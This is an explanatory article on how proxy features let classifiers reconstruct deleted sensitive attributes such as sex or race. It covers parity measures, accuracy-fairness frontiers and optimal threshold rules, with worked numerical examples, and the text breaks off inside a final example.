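# Proxy attributes and the removal of sensitive attributes from classifiers

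## Sensitive attributes, proxies and the accuracy-fairness frontier

A classifier is a statistical model that uses what an organisation knows about a person to return a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether to interview an applicant or refuse a loan. Organisations train classifiers on records of past cases, and where outcomes in those records differ by sex or race, the model tends to reproduce the difference. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have long distrusted the obvious remedy of deleting sex or race from the model's data, because the other data often reveal the deleted attribute. How deletion affects accuracy and fairness depends largely on how completely the remaining data reveal that attribute.

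Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how well models could guess gender from 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men with women who had the same degree and field, similar skills and nearly the same years of experience, so that occupation alone would not reveal gender. They then removed names and email addresses, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then hobbies, and trained models to guess gender from the remaining text. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly drawn man and a randomly drawn woman in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A simple word-counting model fell from 0.85 on the full text to 0.75 on the stripped text, and almost none of that drop came from removing hobbies. BigBird, a language model built for long documents, still scored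 0.82 on the stripped text, where it associated "overhauled" with men and "brainstormed" with women.

A screening model trained on such text can use the same clues. Parasurama and Sedoc give the example of a tool that Amazon was criticised for in 2018. The tool did not take gender as an input, but it had learned from past hiring to favour men's résumés, which more often contained words like "executed" and "captured".

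### Strong proxies and weak ones

A sensitive attribute, written S, is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. For the United States, Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the list varies somewhat by statute. X denotes all the other features in a person's record, Y denotes the outcome the classifier tries to predict (say, success in a job), and Ŷ denotes the classifier's decision.

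A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries statistical information about S. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through many visits taken together. A proxy may not be obvious. Occupation is an ordinary thing to ask a loan applicant, but *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* points out that in many societies it also reveals a good deal about gender.

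A proxy made up of many features is harder to notice than a single feature. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. The correlation was far too small to classify anyone by, but many small correlations can be combined to make an accurate guess. Suppose that each feature follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups, and that the two averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. One such feature allows a correct guess 54 per cent of the time, a hundred independent ones 84 per cent, and four hundred 98 per cent. Real features overlap in what they reveal, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but a browsing history contains a great many features.

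In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classifiers made of explicit rules and showed that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available. For example, a rule that refuses credit in a certain district does not mention race, but if most of the district's residents belong to one racial minority, the rule shuts out that minority. This is redlining, the practice of denying services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there. They formulated it precisely and gave a formal result that connects apparently safe rules to discriminatory ones. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), they named census data as one source of the background knowledge and proposed procedures for combining it with the rules.

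Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the problem its common name, "redundant encoding", and listed it in a catalogue of evils as a way to defeat "fairness through blindness". On Facebook, for example, deleting the profile fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had already found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predict his own. They also noted that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it. Asking developers which proxies they used may therefore miss some.

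### Three levels of access

"The model does not use sex" can mean that the model has no access to a person's sex when it makes a decision, or that it had no access to this information during training.

An aware classifier takes the sensitive attribute S as an input when it decides about a person, while a blind classifier takes only the other features, X. The developers of a blind classifier may still have used S during training to push the model towards equal outcomes. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call this method a disparate learning process. The resulting model can be called a blind parity-trained classifier. It treats two people with identical features the same, whatever their sex, but its weights depend on the sex of the people in the training data.

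In the most restricted case, developers never have S. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite American creditors, who must ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex. Many datasets record S for only some people, because others don't disclose it. The survey distinguishes deliberate omission of S from genuine absence. A developer who omits S from the model but keeps it in a separate file can still check how each group fares, while one who never had it can only estimate this. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, notes that training a fair model typically requires the very data that people are wary of sharing, and proposes training on encrypted copies of the sensitive attribute.

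The simplest form of deletion, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness, is to drop the column S and otherwise train as usual. People choose it because it takes no extra work, an outsider can check it by reading the list of inputs, and nobody has to disclose anything sensitive. Open use of S also often draws more legal scrutiny than indirect use. Another reason is the intuition, which Stanford MSE 125 calls the folk theory of fair machine learning, that a model cannot discriminate by race if race is not an input.

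Some defenders of deletion do not hold the folk theory. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) observe that many models can fit the same data about equally well but differ in how they treat groups. They argue that dropping S can produce one of the fairer models with little or no loss of accuracy. They have in mind cases like an Austrian system for allocating job training to unemployed people, which took gender as an input. Officials defended the system by saying that its predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market.

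*Classification* offers much less support for removing S. It argues that in large feature spaces, a model trained without S uses the redundant encoding of S in the other features and ends up as essentially the same function. When the features are few and encode S poorly, removing S does change the model, but possibly for the worse. For example, the right medication sometimes depends on race for legitimate reasons. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the textbook's equivalence claim assumes rich features and a model that can exploit them, whereas Höltgen and Oliver rely mostly on logistic regression, which can reconstruct S only as well as a weighted sum of the features can.

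### Measuring a disparity

Take an invented employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would succeed in the job | 60 | 40 |
| Selected | 50 | 35 |
| Selected and would succeed | 45 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Share of the would-be successes selected | 75% | 75% |

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b). The employer fails it. The parity gap, the difference between the two rates, is 15 percentage points. (Lipton and colleagues call it the Calders-Verwer gap.)

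The p-% rule compares the same two rates as a ratio and requires the lower to be at least p per cent of the higher. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) recounts that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates the version with p = 80, known as the "80% rule". Here the ratio is 35/50, or 70 per cent, so the employer fails again. With 50 men selected, it would have to select 40 women to pass. When selection is rare, the gap can be small even though the ratio is low. An employer who selects 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women has a gap of one percentage point but a ratio of 50 per cent.

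Equal opportunity requires that, among the people who would succeed, each group has the same chance of selection. The employer in the table meets this requirement, at 75 per cent for both groups. The same decisions are therefore fair by equal opportunity but unfair by demographic parity, because men and women differ in how many would succeed, as the second row of the table shows. Someone who thinks this difference reflects past injustice or a biased way of measuring success will care more about demographic parity, while someone who takes it at face value will probably prefer equal opportunity. Most of the results about deleting sensitive attributes concern demographic parity.

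### The frontier and the curves below it

Closing a parity gap usually costs accuracy. To select more women the employer has to move further down its ranking of female applicants, to select fewer men it has to turn away some it expected to do well, and either way it gets more predictions wrong. The accuracy-fairness frontier records the smallest price at which this is possible. For each permitted parity gap α it gives

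F(α) = the maximum of P(Ŷ = Y) over all classifiers whose parity gap is at most α.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, define the frontier this way for several fairness measures at once and call it the "fairness Pareto frontier". The maximum is taken over all possible classifiers, assuming unlimited data and computing power. The frontier therefore depends only on the joint distribution of S, X and Y in the population, not on the choice of algorithm.

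An experiment plots the curve of a particular training method run at several settings, rather than the frontier itself. At the level of the whole population, that curve lies on or below the frontier. A low curve may mean that the population allows nothing better or that the method is poor. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues devised a procedure that bounds the frontier from above. They tried it on two widely used datasets, Adult (incomes from the US census) and COMPAS (reoffending), with equality of error rates as the fairness measure. Two existing methods came very close to the bound. They trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error, so the finding is about what those methods can reach in principle. It still suggests that a better algorithm could gain little on these datasets.

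The definition leaves open which inputs the classifier may receive. The maximum gives the aware frontier if the classifier may receive both X and S, and the blind frontier if S is deleted and it may receive only X. The blind frontier can never lie above the aware one, because an aware classifier can ignore S. It may lie strictly below because the best aware classifiers under a parity constraint use group-specific thresholds (cut-offs on the predicted probability that differ by group), which a blind classifier can imitate only as well as it can tell the groups apart.

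Some of the accuracy lost to demographic parity would be lost even if the classifier kept the sensitive attribute. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that under exact demographic parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates (the share of each group with the good outcome). In the table the base rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10 per cent or more. This would hold even for a classifier with complete information about every applicant, including sex.

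### How much the features give away

The conditional probability P(S | X), the chance that a person with features X belongs to a given group, is the natural way to describe what X reveals about S. If it equals the group's overall share whatever the features are, X does not encode S. If it is always 0 or 1, X fully encodes S, and some function g computes it exactly as S = g(X). In real data, the encoding is usually partial. Lipton and colleagues call strict redundancy, where X fully encodes S, unlikely and study it as an edge case.

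A single number is also useful. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions, which is half the sum, over all possible records x, of the absolute difference between P(x | S = a) and P(x | S = b). It runs from 0, when the groups look identical, to 1, when no record could come from both. Let balanced accuracy be the average of two shares, the share of men whom a guesser identifies correctly and the share of women. Then the best balanced accuracy that anyone can reach in guessing the group is

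(1 + TV) / 2.

The best guesser labels a record "man" if it is more common among men than among women, and "woman" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the share of men and the share of women it labels "man". That difference is the total variation distance (TV). *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) connects the lowest possible balanced error to TV, and *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives an explicit expression for the error. Subtracting that expression from 1 gives the balanced accuracy formula above.

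Suppose the only feature left on a résumé is the continuity of the applicant's work history, and that equal numbers of men and women apply.

| Work history | Men | Women | Difference (points) | Chance that the applicant is a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 70% | 40% | 30 | 64% |
| Short break | 20% | 30% | 10 | 40% |
| Long break | 10% | 30% | 20 | 25% |

The differences add up to 60 points, so TV is 0.30 and the best balanced accuracy is 65 per cent. Guessing "man" for an unbroken history and "woman" otherwise achieves this, since it is right for 70 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women, an average of 65 per cent. No value in the last column is 0 or 100 per cent, so the encoding is partial.

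TV also limits the parity gap of a blind classifier, because any hiring decision can be used as a guess at the group. The employer above selected 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. Someone who guessed "man" for each person selected and "woman" for each person rejected would be right about 50 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women, an average of 57.5 per cent. That equals (1 + 0.15) / 2, where 0.15 is the parity gap. The best possible guesser is right (1 + TV) / 2 of the time, so the gap cannot exceed TV. With work history as the only feature, the gap can be at most 30 points, which an employer reaches by selecting everyone with an unbroken history and nobody else. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a bound of this kind and uses it to train models against an adversary that tries to guess the group. Feldman and colleagues had taken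 a related step in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), restating the 80% rule in terms of a classifier's error rates.

In practice nobody knows the true distributions, so researchers train a model to predict S and report how well it does. Ceccon and colleagues use the AUC of such a model as their measure of proxy strength. On fresh data, the model's performance gives a lower bound on how much the features reveal about S. When Parasurama and Sedoc switched to a stronger model, the AUC on identical stripped résumés rose from 0.75 to 0.82. If that model's scores follow normal curves of equal width in the two groups, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 74 per cent and a TV of roughly 0.48. The hundred weak features from earlier give a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent and a TV of 0.68, but even with these features about one person in six has a record more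 typical of the other group.

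## When the remaining features fully encode the attribute

Suppose an employer deletes sex from its records but keeps each applicant's title, and every man is "Mr" and every woman "Ms". The employer has removed a column without losing any information. The effect on the accuracy-fairness frontier depends on how the best classifier would have used sex if the employer had kept that column.

### The best rule that can use the attribute

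Let p be the probability that a person would succeed, given everything on record including sex: p = P(Y = 1 | X, S). Let d be 1 if the classifier selects the person and 0 if it does not. A decision is correct if the classifier selects someone who would succeed or rejects someone who would not, so

accuracy = E[Yd + (1 − Y)(1 − d)] = 1 − E[Y] + 2E[d(p − 0.5)],

where E denotes the average over the population. Lipton and colleagues start from this identity. (They print the constant as E[Y] + 1, a harmless slip, because the constant does not depend on the decisions.) Only the last term responds to the classifier. Selecting a person whose p is 0.9 adds 0.4 to the sum inside it, and selecting one whose p is 0.3 takes away 0.2. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule therefore selects everyone above 0.5, man or woman.

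If the classifier must select a fixed share of each group, say half the men and half the women, the most accurate rule selects the people with the highest p in each group. If it selected a woman with p = 0.45 and rejected another with p = 0.55, swapping them would raise accuracy without changing either group's selection rate. The best rule is therefore a cut-off on p within each group. Men and women usually differ in how p is distributed, so the cut-off that selects half the men will usually not select half the women. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates but does not specify the rate. Since the swap works for any pair of rates, the most accurate classifier under demographic parity also uses a cut-off within each group.

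Lipton and colleagues extended earlier work on exact parity to the p-% rule and to a permitted parity gap. The rule has the same form under both constraints, with different thresholds. That form also applies with a limit on the total number of places, and with a "do no harm" condition that protects every member of the disadvantaged group whom the unconstrained rule would have selected. Their proof assumes that p is spread continuously between 0 and 1. If many people share the same p, the employer may have to draw lots at the cut-off.

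How far each cut-off moves depends on the size of the group. Rejecting a man whose p is 0.6 costs some accuracy and brings the men's selection rate down a little. Selecting a woman whose p is 0.4 costs the same accuracy, but if there are fewer women than men, it moves the women's rate by more. At the optimum, the last step taken in each group must buy the same reduction in the gap for the same loss of accuracy. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the resulting thresholds:

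1/2 + λ/(2π) for the group with the higher selection rate, and 1/2 − λ/(2π) for the other,

where π is the group's own share of the population and λ sets how much weight fairness gets. At λ = 0 both groups have the ordinary cut-off of 0.5. Raising λ traces out the whole frontier, and λ never needs to exceed the share of the larger group.

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, with p spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 among men and from 0 to 0.8 among women. The base rates are then 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women.

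| Permitted gap (points) | Cut-off for men | Cut-off for women | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 71.25% |
| 12.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 56.25% | 43.75% | 70.94% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 70.00% |

For permitted gaps α up to 0.25, the frontier is F(α) = 0.7125 − 0.2(0.25 − α)². Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.31 percentage points, and closing the second half lowers it by another 0.94, because the employer first changes its decisions on the applicants it was least sure about. A common cut-off anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 would leave the gap at 25 points. If men made up 80 per cent of applicants, exact parity would require cut-offs of 0.54 for men and 0.34 for women, so the women's cut-off would move four times as far from 0.5 as the men's.

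The calculation used only the distribution of p in each group, not the individual features. Sharma and colleagues use this to estimate the frontier from probabilities and group labels alone.

### When the best rule rejects from the top

Demographic parity counts selection as equally good for everyone selected. But a loan is not equally good for someone who will repay it and someone who will default, and some medical treatments harm people who do not have the disease. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) generalise the threshold result to such cases. They let the decision maker assign a value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, as long as the correct decision is always worth more than the wrong one. The people affected have their own values for these combinations, without that restriction. A group's benefit is the average of its members' values. Unfairness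 can be any single score computed from the groups' benefits, such as the difference between them or, following the philosopher John Rawls, a score that depends only on the worst-off group's benefit.

Their first theorem is that, for any achievable level of benefit to a single group, the best rule for the decision maker is a single cut-off on p, though it may be an upper bound (selecting everyone below it) instead of the usual lower bound. The proof generalizes the swap above. If a rule is not already a cut-off, one can adjust the selection at two values of p so that the group's benefit stays the same and the decision maker gains. It follows that every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to each group, at every level of fairness, which is the second theorem. If a rule did not use a cut-off in some group, replacing it there with the cut-off that gives the group the same benefit would help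 the decision maker and leave the fairness score unchanged, so the original rule could not have been on the frontier.

Whether upper bounds can occur depends on what a person gains from selection. When the fairness score averages benefit over the whole group, that expected gain is linear in p. Under demographic parity the gain is positive and the same for every p, so the best cut-offs are always lower bounds. Upper bounds become possible if the gain crosses zero between p = 0 and p = 1. They can also occur if the score covers only people who received a given decision, for example by requiring the same success rate among those selected in each group.

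Wilms and Heitz illustrate the crossing with two synthetic groups of equal size, whose average p is 0.45 and 0.625. Selection is worth +1 to a person with the good outcome and −1 to a person without it, which could describe a treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy. The decision maker gains 1 from each correct selection and loses 0.5 from each wrong one, and so would select everyone whose p is above one third if fairness did not matter. When the permitted difference in benefit shrinks to about 0.18, the best rule selects everyone in the second group. Below 0.18, it rejects some members of that group, starting with those whose p is highest. In the medical example, doctors would lower the group's average benefit by refusing treatment to the patients most likely to be ill.

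This is within-group reordering, in which the rule selects a person over a member of the same group who has a higher p. Here the rule has full access to the sensitive attribute, so the reordering results from the fairness score rather than from deleting the attribute. Under demographic parity, an aware classifier on the frontier never reorders people within a group.

### Copying an aware rule

Let f(x, s) be any aware rule, good or bad, and suppose that X fully encodes S, so that S = g(X). Then the blind rule

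h(x) = f(x, g(x))

makes the same decision as f for every person in the population. In the example, the employer would apply the cut-off of 0.60 to everyone called "Mr" and 0.40 to everyone called "Ms". Accuracy, the parity gap and any other measure based on the decisions come out identical. Every point on the aware frontier is thus open to blind classifiers. Since the blind frontier can never lie above the aware one, the two coincide.

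The argument does not depend on demographic parity or on there being only two groups. Nor does it require good intentions. Lipton and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful blind parity-trained classifier could implement any form of different treatment by group, which includes an employer's wish to keep women out. (Whether the law should treat the copy like the original is a separate question.)

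The formula for the best fair classifier leads to the same conclusion. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), this classifier corrects the ordinary threshold by a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group, whether or not the classifier receives the attribute. When the remaining features fully encode the attribute, one of these probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, so the blind classifier applies exactly the same correction as an aware one.

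A blind classifier can be unfair even when the frontiers are equal. If the employer deletes sex and trains for accuracy alone, full encoding means that P(Y = 1 | X) equals P(Y = 1 | X, S), so the most accurate rule and its 25-point parity gap stay the same. To reach the row with no gap, the employer needs to add a parity requirement to training. Lipton and colleagues expect a sufficiently powerful model under such a requirement to reconstruct the attribute without being programmed to, because doing so satisfies the requirement in the way that loses the least accuracy. Wilms and Heitz saw a blind model approximate group-specific thresholds in this way on the Adult income data.

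This also gives developers an odd incentive to collect features that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job. Such features help a blind classifier trained for parity, although they are useless to an aware one. An employer barred from using the sex column would have a reason to start asking applicants for titles such as Mr. or Ms.

### When the copy is almost exact

Perfect encoding is rare, but some data come close. Purchases allow near-perfect classification of gender, according to research cited in *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021). Suppose that g misclassifies a share ε of all people, made up of a share ε₁ of men and a share ε₂ of women.

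The copied rule can differ from the original only for people whom g puts in the wrong group. It therefore changes the decision for at most a share ε of the population, and accuracy falls by at most ε. The men's selection rate moves by at most ε₁, the women's by at most ε₂, and the parity gap by at most the sum of the two. In terms of the frontiers,

F_blind(α + ε₁ + ε₂) ≥ F_aware(α) − ε.

A small overall ε is not enough to protect a small group. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population and g is wrong about 2 per cent of the population, all the errors could fall on the minority and affect 40 per cent of its members. The minority's selection rate could then move by as much as 40 points.

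The bounds describe the worst case, and a threshold rule usually does much better. In the employer example, with cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.40, suppose that 4 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women have the wrong title on file, that these mistakes are unrelated to p, and that sex adds nothing to the prediction of success once the other features are known. A man recorded as "Ms" faces the lower cut-off, which changes the decision only if his p lies between 0.40 and 0.60, as it does for a quarter of men. So 1 per cent of men gain a place and, by the same reasoning, 1 per cent of women lose one. The selection rates become 51 and 49 per cent. Accuracy stays at 70 per cent, because the people affected have an average p of 0.5. An aware classifier with the same two-point gap could reach 70.19 per cent, so the copied rule is about a fifth of a percentage point below the frontier. The bounds allowed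 a loss of four points of accuracy and eight of parity. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

### Why a trained model may fall short

Deleting a fully encoded attribute does not change which rules are possible, so it adds nothing to what Wang and colleagues call aleatoric discrimination, the part that the population fixes. But a training method may not find those rules, so deletion can add in several ways to epistemic discrimination, which comes from modelling choices and from not knowing the best rule.

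The model may be too simple to compute g. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of success, and on that scale cut-offs of 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women require men to score 0.81 higher. If titles are on file, the model can apply this difference by lowering the weight on "Mr" by 0.81. But suppose one office gives men odd application numbers and women even ones, the other does the reverse, and each receives equal numbers of men and women. The office and the number together determine sex, but neither alone gives any information about it, and no weighted sum of the two columns can recover it. A decision tree could recover it by checking the office and then the number. Logistic regression may be too rigid even with titles on file. If experience predicts success more strongly for men than for women, the best aware rule weighs it differently by sex, and the blind model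 can copy this only if the developer adds a column that combines title with experience. This is why Lipton and colleagues write "sufficiently powerful", and Wilms and Heitz likewise expect a trained model to approach the optimum only as far as its structure allows.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights so that a model does not fit noise, can also keep the model from using the encoded attribute. For example, two test scores that are identical for women and differ by 0.01 for men fully encode sex, but the model needs weights of 81 and −81 to turn that difference into a shift of 0.81. A penalty on squared weights is twenty thousand times as large for this pair as for a single weight of 0.81 on a title. The model will almost certainly leave the parity gap open, or close it in some less accurate way.

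The amount of training data also matters. First names come close to revealing sex, but a model cannot use a name that never appeared in its training records. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how the frontier achievable with limited data differs from the population frontier.

Scarce data can also be a reason not to use the attribute. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares a blind classifier with separate classifiers for each group, judging both by the loss of the worse-off group. If the distributions are known and the classifiers can use any rule, separate classifiers are never worse. They bring little benefit when the groups' features are distributed very differently, which fits the equivalence, since a blind classifier can then infer the group from the features. With few records, however, the smaller group's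 classifier may fit noise and perform worse than a blind classifier trained on everyone.

### Withholding information from someone else

Deleting S cannot improve the population frontier, even with these practical failures, because blind rules are a subset of aware ones. This holds however well or badly the features encode S. Höltgen and Oliver argue that dropping S can produce a fairer model, but a developer with access to S could have chosen that same point.

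But the developer may not want to choose it. The bank or hospital that builds the classifier may care only about accuracy, and a regulator who cares about fairness may control only which data the builder sees. Liang and colleagues model this with a designer who can drop, coarsen or add noise to an input, and an agent who then picks the rule that minimises a weighted sum of the two groups' errors. They cite a 1997 case in which Berkeley administrators grouped applicants' law school test scores into bands before the admissions committee saw them. They define fairness as a small difference between the groups' error rates, so their results do not automatically apply to demographic parity.

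Withholding an input can be the best policy in this setting. In one example, half the members of each of two groups, Red and Blue, have the good outcome, and the only useful input is a test that is always right for Red and right 60 per cent of the time for Blue. Without the test, the agent can only guess, so both groups have an error rate of 50 per cent. Using the test lowers the error rate to 0 for Red and 40 per cent for Blue. A designer who puts equality first prefers to ban the test. Releasing a noisy version of the result would not help, because any information about the result is more informative about Red.

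In this example, however, the withheld input is the test, and banning it makes sense only because group membership is unavailable. A designer who knows who is Red can add noise to the Red results alone until both groups have an error rate of 40 per cent, which is as equal as the ban and better for everyone. Liang and colleagues argue that if a university is not allowed to consider race in admissions, it may have reason to drop test scores as well if it cares enough about fairness.

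For a ban on group membership itself, the relevant condition is called strict group balance. The inputs are strictly balanced if Red has a lower error rate than Blue under the rule that is best for Red, and Blue has a lower error rate than Red under the rule that is best for Blue. Excluding group membership then leaves every designer who prefers lower errors and a smaller gap between them strictly worse off. If strict balance fails, at least one such designer is not made strictly worse off, as long as the agent would rather follow either group's best rule than decide with no information.

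The condition can fail in real data. In a dataset of 48,784 hospital patients, the rule for predicting serious illness that best suited Black patients misclassified about 4.2 per cent of them but only about 1.9 per cent of white patients. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), calls such inputs "group skewed" and states the result the other way round, saying that banning group identity is strictly suboptimal when there is no group skew.

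These results assume that a designer can blur the data, and they compare the best outcome with the input to the best outcome without it. A regulator who can only release the input in full or ban it may prefer a ban, even where selective blurring would be better than either.

If the other features fully reveal the group, deleting the sensitive attribute alone leaves the agent with the same information, so it will choose the same rule. To change the outcome, such a regulator would have to withhold the features that reveal the group or make them less precise.

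## When the remaining features only partly encode the attribute

If the employer drops titles as well as sex and keeps only features such as work history, which predict an applicant's sex imperfectly, a blind classifier can no longer apply one cut-off to men and another to women. It can only adjust the cut-off according to the probability that an applicant is a man, and for some applicants it will move the cut-off in the wrong direction for their sex.

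### The best blind rule

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the most accurate rule of this kind. Let η(x) be P(Y = 1 | X = x), the chance that a person with features x succeeds. Let η_S(x) be P(S = 1 | X = x), the chance that this person belongs to group 1, which here stands for the group that an unconstrained classifier selects more often. The rule selects the person if

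η(x) − c − λ(η_S(x) − c̄) > 0.

The constant c is the ordinary cut-off, which is 0.5 if both kinds of error count equally. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the classifier gives up for fairness, and at λ = 0 the classifier uses only the ordinary cut-off. The constant c̄ is the value of η_S at which the correction is zero. When the parity gap measures unfairness, c̄ equals π, group 1's share of the population.

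The formula follows from writing accuracy and the parity gap as averages of the same form. A blind decision d depends only on X, so the accuracy identity holds with η in place of p:

accuracy = 1 − E[Y] + 2E[d(η(X) − 0.5)],

parity gap = E[d(η_S(X) − π)] / (π(1 − π)).

Selecting anyone whose η_S is above π counts towards a wider gap, even if that person belongs to group 0. With a penalty λ on the gap, the rule can judge each record separately by comparing η − 0.5, the gain in accuracy from selecting the person, with λ(η_S − π), the loss in fairness. If the two are equal, either decision is optimal, and the classifier may have to choose at random among such people to hit its target. For the p-% rule, c̄ also depends on p. With equal groups and p = 80, it is 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

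If the other features fully determine the group, η_S is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to a constant cut-off on η for each group, c + λ(1 − c̄) for group 1 and c − λc̄ for group 0. These are the thresholds of Sharma and colleagues with λ on a different scale. In the employer example, with equal numbers of men and women, cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.40 correspond to λ = 0.2.

A classifier that uses only work history can be given the same λ. An applicant with an unbroken history has a 64 per cent chance of being a man, so the cut-off is about 0.53. It falls to 0.48 for a short break and 0.45 for a long one. These cut-offs are much closer together than the aware classifier's 0.60 and 0.40, so a λ that closes the gap for that classifier will usually leave part of it open for the blind one. Everyone with the same history also gets the same cut-off. A woman who never interrupted her career faces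 the highest one because most people with her record are men.

### Equal selection rates, lower accuracy

Lipton and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that a blind rule is never more accurate than the best aware rule when both select the same share of each group.

The proof compares the people on whom the two rules disagree. The aware rule selects, within each group, the required share of people with the highest p, where p is again the chance of success given everything on record including S. In a group s, some people get a place only under the aware rule and others only under the blind rule. Both rules fill the same number of places in the group, so these two sets have the same size. Call it m_s, as a share of the whole population. Everyone in the first set has a p at or above the group's cut-off, and everyone in the second has a p at or below it. The difference in accuracy is therefore

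2 × Σ m_s × (average p in the first set − average p in the second set),

summed over the groups, and no term in the sum can be negative. Lipton and colleagues assume that p varies continuously, in which case the difference is zero only if the two rules are the same.

If the blind rule is less accurate at the same selection rates, it must reorder people within at least one group, selecting people from the second set over members of the same group who have a higher p.

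This happens because the best blind rule's cut-off rises with η_S, which varies among people of the same sex. With the cut-offs above, the employer rejects a woman with an unbroken history and a 50 per cent chance of success, but selects a woman with a long break and a 46 per cent chance. Reordering can also occur because the aware rule ranks people by p, while the blind rule can use only η, which averages over the groups. If a long break predicts failure for men but not for women, it lowers η for women too.

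The theorem holds the selection rates fixed. A blind classifier may incur a separate loss if it cannot reach the best rates without unacceptable trade-offs.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size. In group A, 70 per cent of people have high merit, compared with 30 per cent in group B. In both groups, people of high merit succeed with probability 0.8 and people of low merit with probability 0.3. The classifier receives each person's merit and one other feature, Z, which has the value "A" or "B" and matches the person's group with probability r. Among people of equal merit, Z is unrelated to success. Z could be a hobby, or hair length, which Lipton and colleagues used in a simulation of hiring.

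Without a fairness requirement, the best rule selects everyone of high merit. It is correct for 80 per cent of the people it selects and 70 per cent of those it rejects, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. It selects 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

An aware classifier closes this gap by also selecting low-merit members of B. Among 1,000 people, 500 in each group, narrowing the gap by one point requires changing five decisions. Selecting five more low-merit people loses two correct decisions on average, because rejecting a low-merit person is correct 70 per cent of the time and selecting one is correct only 30 per cent of the time. Rejecting five high-merit members of A would lose three. The best rule at exact parity therefore selects everyone of high merit and 200 of the 350 low-merit members of B, chosen by lot. Its accuracy is 67 per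 cent, as is that of a blind classifier with r = 1.

With r = 0.6, the blind classifier receives four kinds of record. The table shows the effect, per 1,000 people, of reversing the unconstrained decision for everyone with a given kind of record.

| Merit | Z | People | In A | In B | Gap closed (points) | Correct decisions lost | Lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | "A" | 270 | 210 | 60 | 30 | 162 | 5.4 |
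| High | "B" | 230 | 140 | 90 | 10 | 138 | 13.8 |
| Low | "A" | 230 | 90 | 140 | 10 | 92 | 9.2 |
| Low | "B" | 270 | 60 | 210 | 30 | 108 | 3.6 |

The step that loses the fewest correct decisions per point of the gap closed is to select all 270 low-merit people whose Z is "B". Sixty of them belong to A, and selecting those 60 widens the gap, so closing a point now loses 3.6 correct decisions instead of 2. This step closes 30 points and loses 108 correct decisions. For the other 10 points, the step that loses the fewest is to reject a third of the high-merit people whose Z is "A", which loses another 54. Accuracy falls from 75 to 58.8 per cent.

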